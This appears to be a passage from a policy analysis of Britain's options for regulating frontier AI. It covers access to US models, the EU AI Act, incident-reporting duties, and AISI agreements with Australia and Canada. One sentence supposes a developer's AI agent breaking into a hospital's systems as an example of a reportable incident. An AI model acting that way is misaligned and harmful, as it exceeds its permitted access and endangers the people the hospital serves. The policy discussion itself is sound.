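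But the voluntary system didn't guarantee access either, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The EU's experience suggests that developers don't leave a large market as soon as it regulates them. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from attackers and report serious incidents promptly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

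Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith uses the figures to warn about regulation, but its effect may be small. If European rules caused the whole difference between the UK and the EU, they delayed or blocked four releases in every hundred. The AI Act's share may be smaller, since the EU also applies other demanding laws to technology companies. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it, and a few withheld models could include the ones defenders most need.

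In the EU, the duty to evaluate a model falls mainly on its developer, so regulators still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The European Commission can examine a model itself, but its powers are designed for models on the European market and would be of little help with one that a company supplies only to Americans.

The Trump administration, by contrast, wants companies to regulate themselves on safety, which leaves them a good deal of freedom over how they test their models. Its September agreement with them is only "morally binding". But it has been quite willing to control which foreigners can use or examine those models. This combination is bad for Britain, which cannot rely on American rules to make the models safe or on American companies being free to decide whether to give it access.

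Reynolds's argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents. A developer doesn't have to send anyone an unreleased model to tell a hospital that the developer's agent has broken into its systems, and the US government has less reason to object. The duty would also be easier to enforce than compulsory testing, because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Britain. Developers might search less carefully for incidents if each discovery could lead to a fine. Parliament could reduce this risk by punishing late reports and concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, and by requiring companies to monitor their agents during tests.

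Some people in business want ministers to go further. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency about training data "a condition of operating here". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the government's focus on incident reporting but warned against heavy-handed regulation that would harm competitiveness. The reporting duty described above is compatible with both views if it covers only a few companies and defines an incident clearly.

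As host of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, Prime Minister Burnham also wants an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. If developers faced the same expectations in every large market, no country would need to fear losing them to another. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and when Burnham called for a single set of global principles in September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

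### Agreements with Australia and Canada

Britain has also made smaller agreements with friendly countries. On 25 May 2026, Narayan and the Australian minister Andrew Charlton signed a memorandum in Canberra between AISI and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institutes will share information about what frontier models can do, do research together, develop good testing practice and perhaps exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

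In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. They will work on compatible security standards, so that each can recognise the other's, and explore coordinated evaluations. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand.

These agreements are poor insurance against losing access to American models. Insurance works when those sharing a risk are unlikely to suffer the loss at the same time. Australia and Canada have no leading frontier developers, and when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the US, neither had a copy to share. The Five Eyes channels don't remove the dependence on the US, because the US belongs to the alliance and members normally need the originating country's permission to pass on secret information.

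The agreements are more useful for work that the US government cannot stop. Anyone can test a model released for download, which includes most of the leading Chinese ones, and the three institutes can divide that work. Common standards could also give the three countries more bargaining power. Together they have about 140 million people, twice Britain's population but less than a third of the EU's. A developer might accept one test that satisfied all three governments but refuse to do a separate test for each.

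The international network that AISI coordinates is larger, with ten members including the US, the EU, Singapore and Kenya, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). But a shared method for testing models is of limited use to a country that has no access to them.

Allies may be able to help one another most by sharing warnings about incidents. The Australian portal breach happened within about five weeks of the signing in Canberra, but the published description of that agreement covers capabilities, research and testing, and doesn't mention incident warnings. The two governments could add them without asking any company or the US. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would restrict the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, so British officials could send such a warning to Australia or Canada but might not be able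 to send it to Singapore or Kenya.
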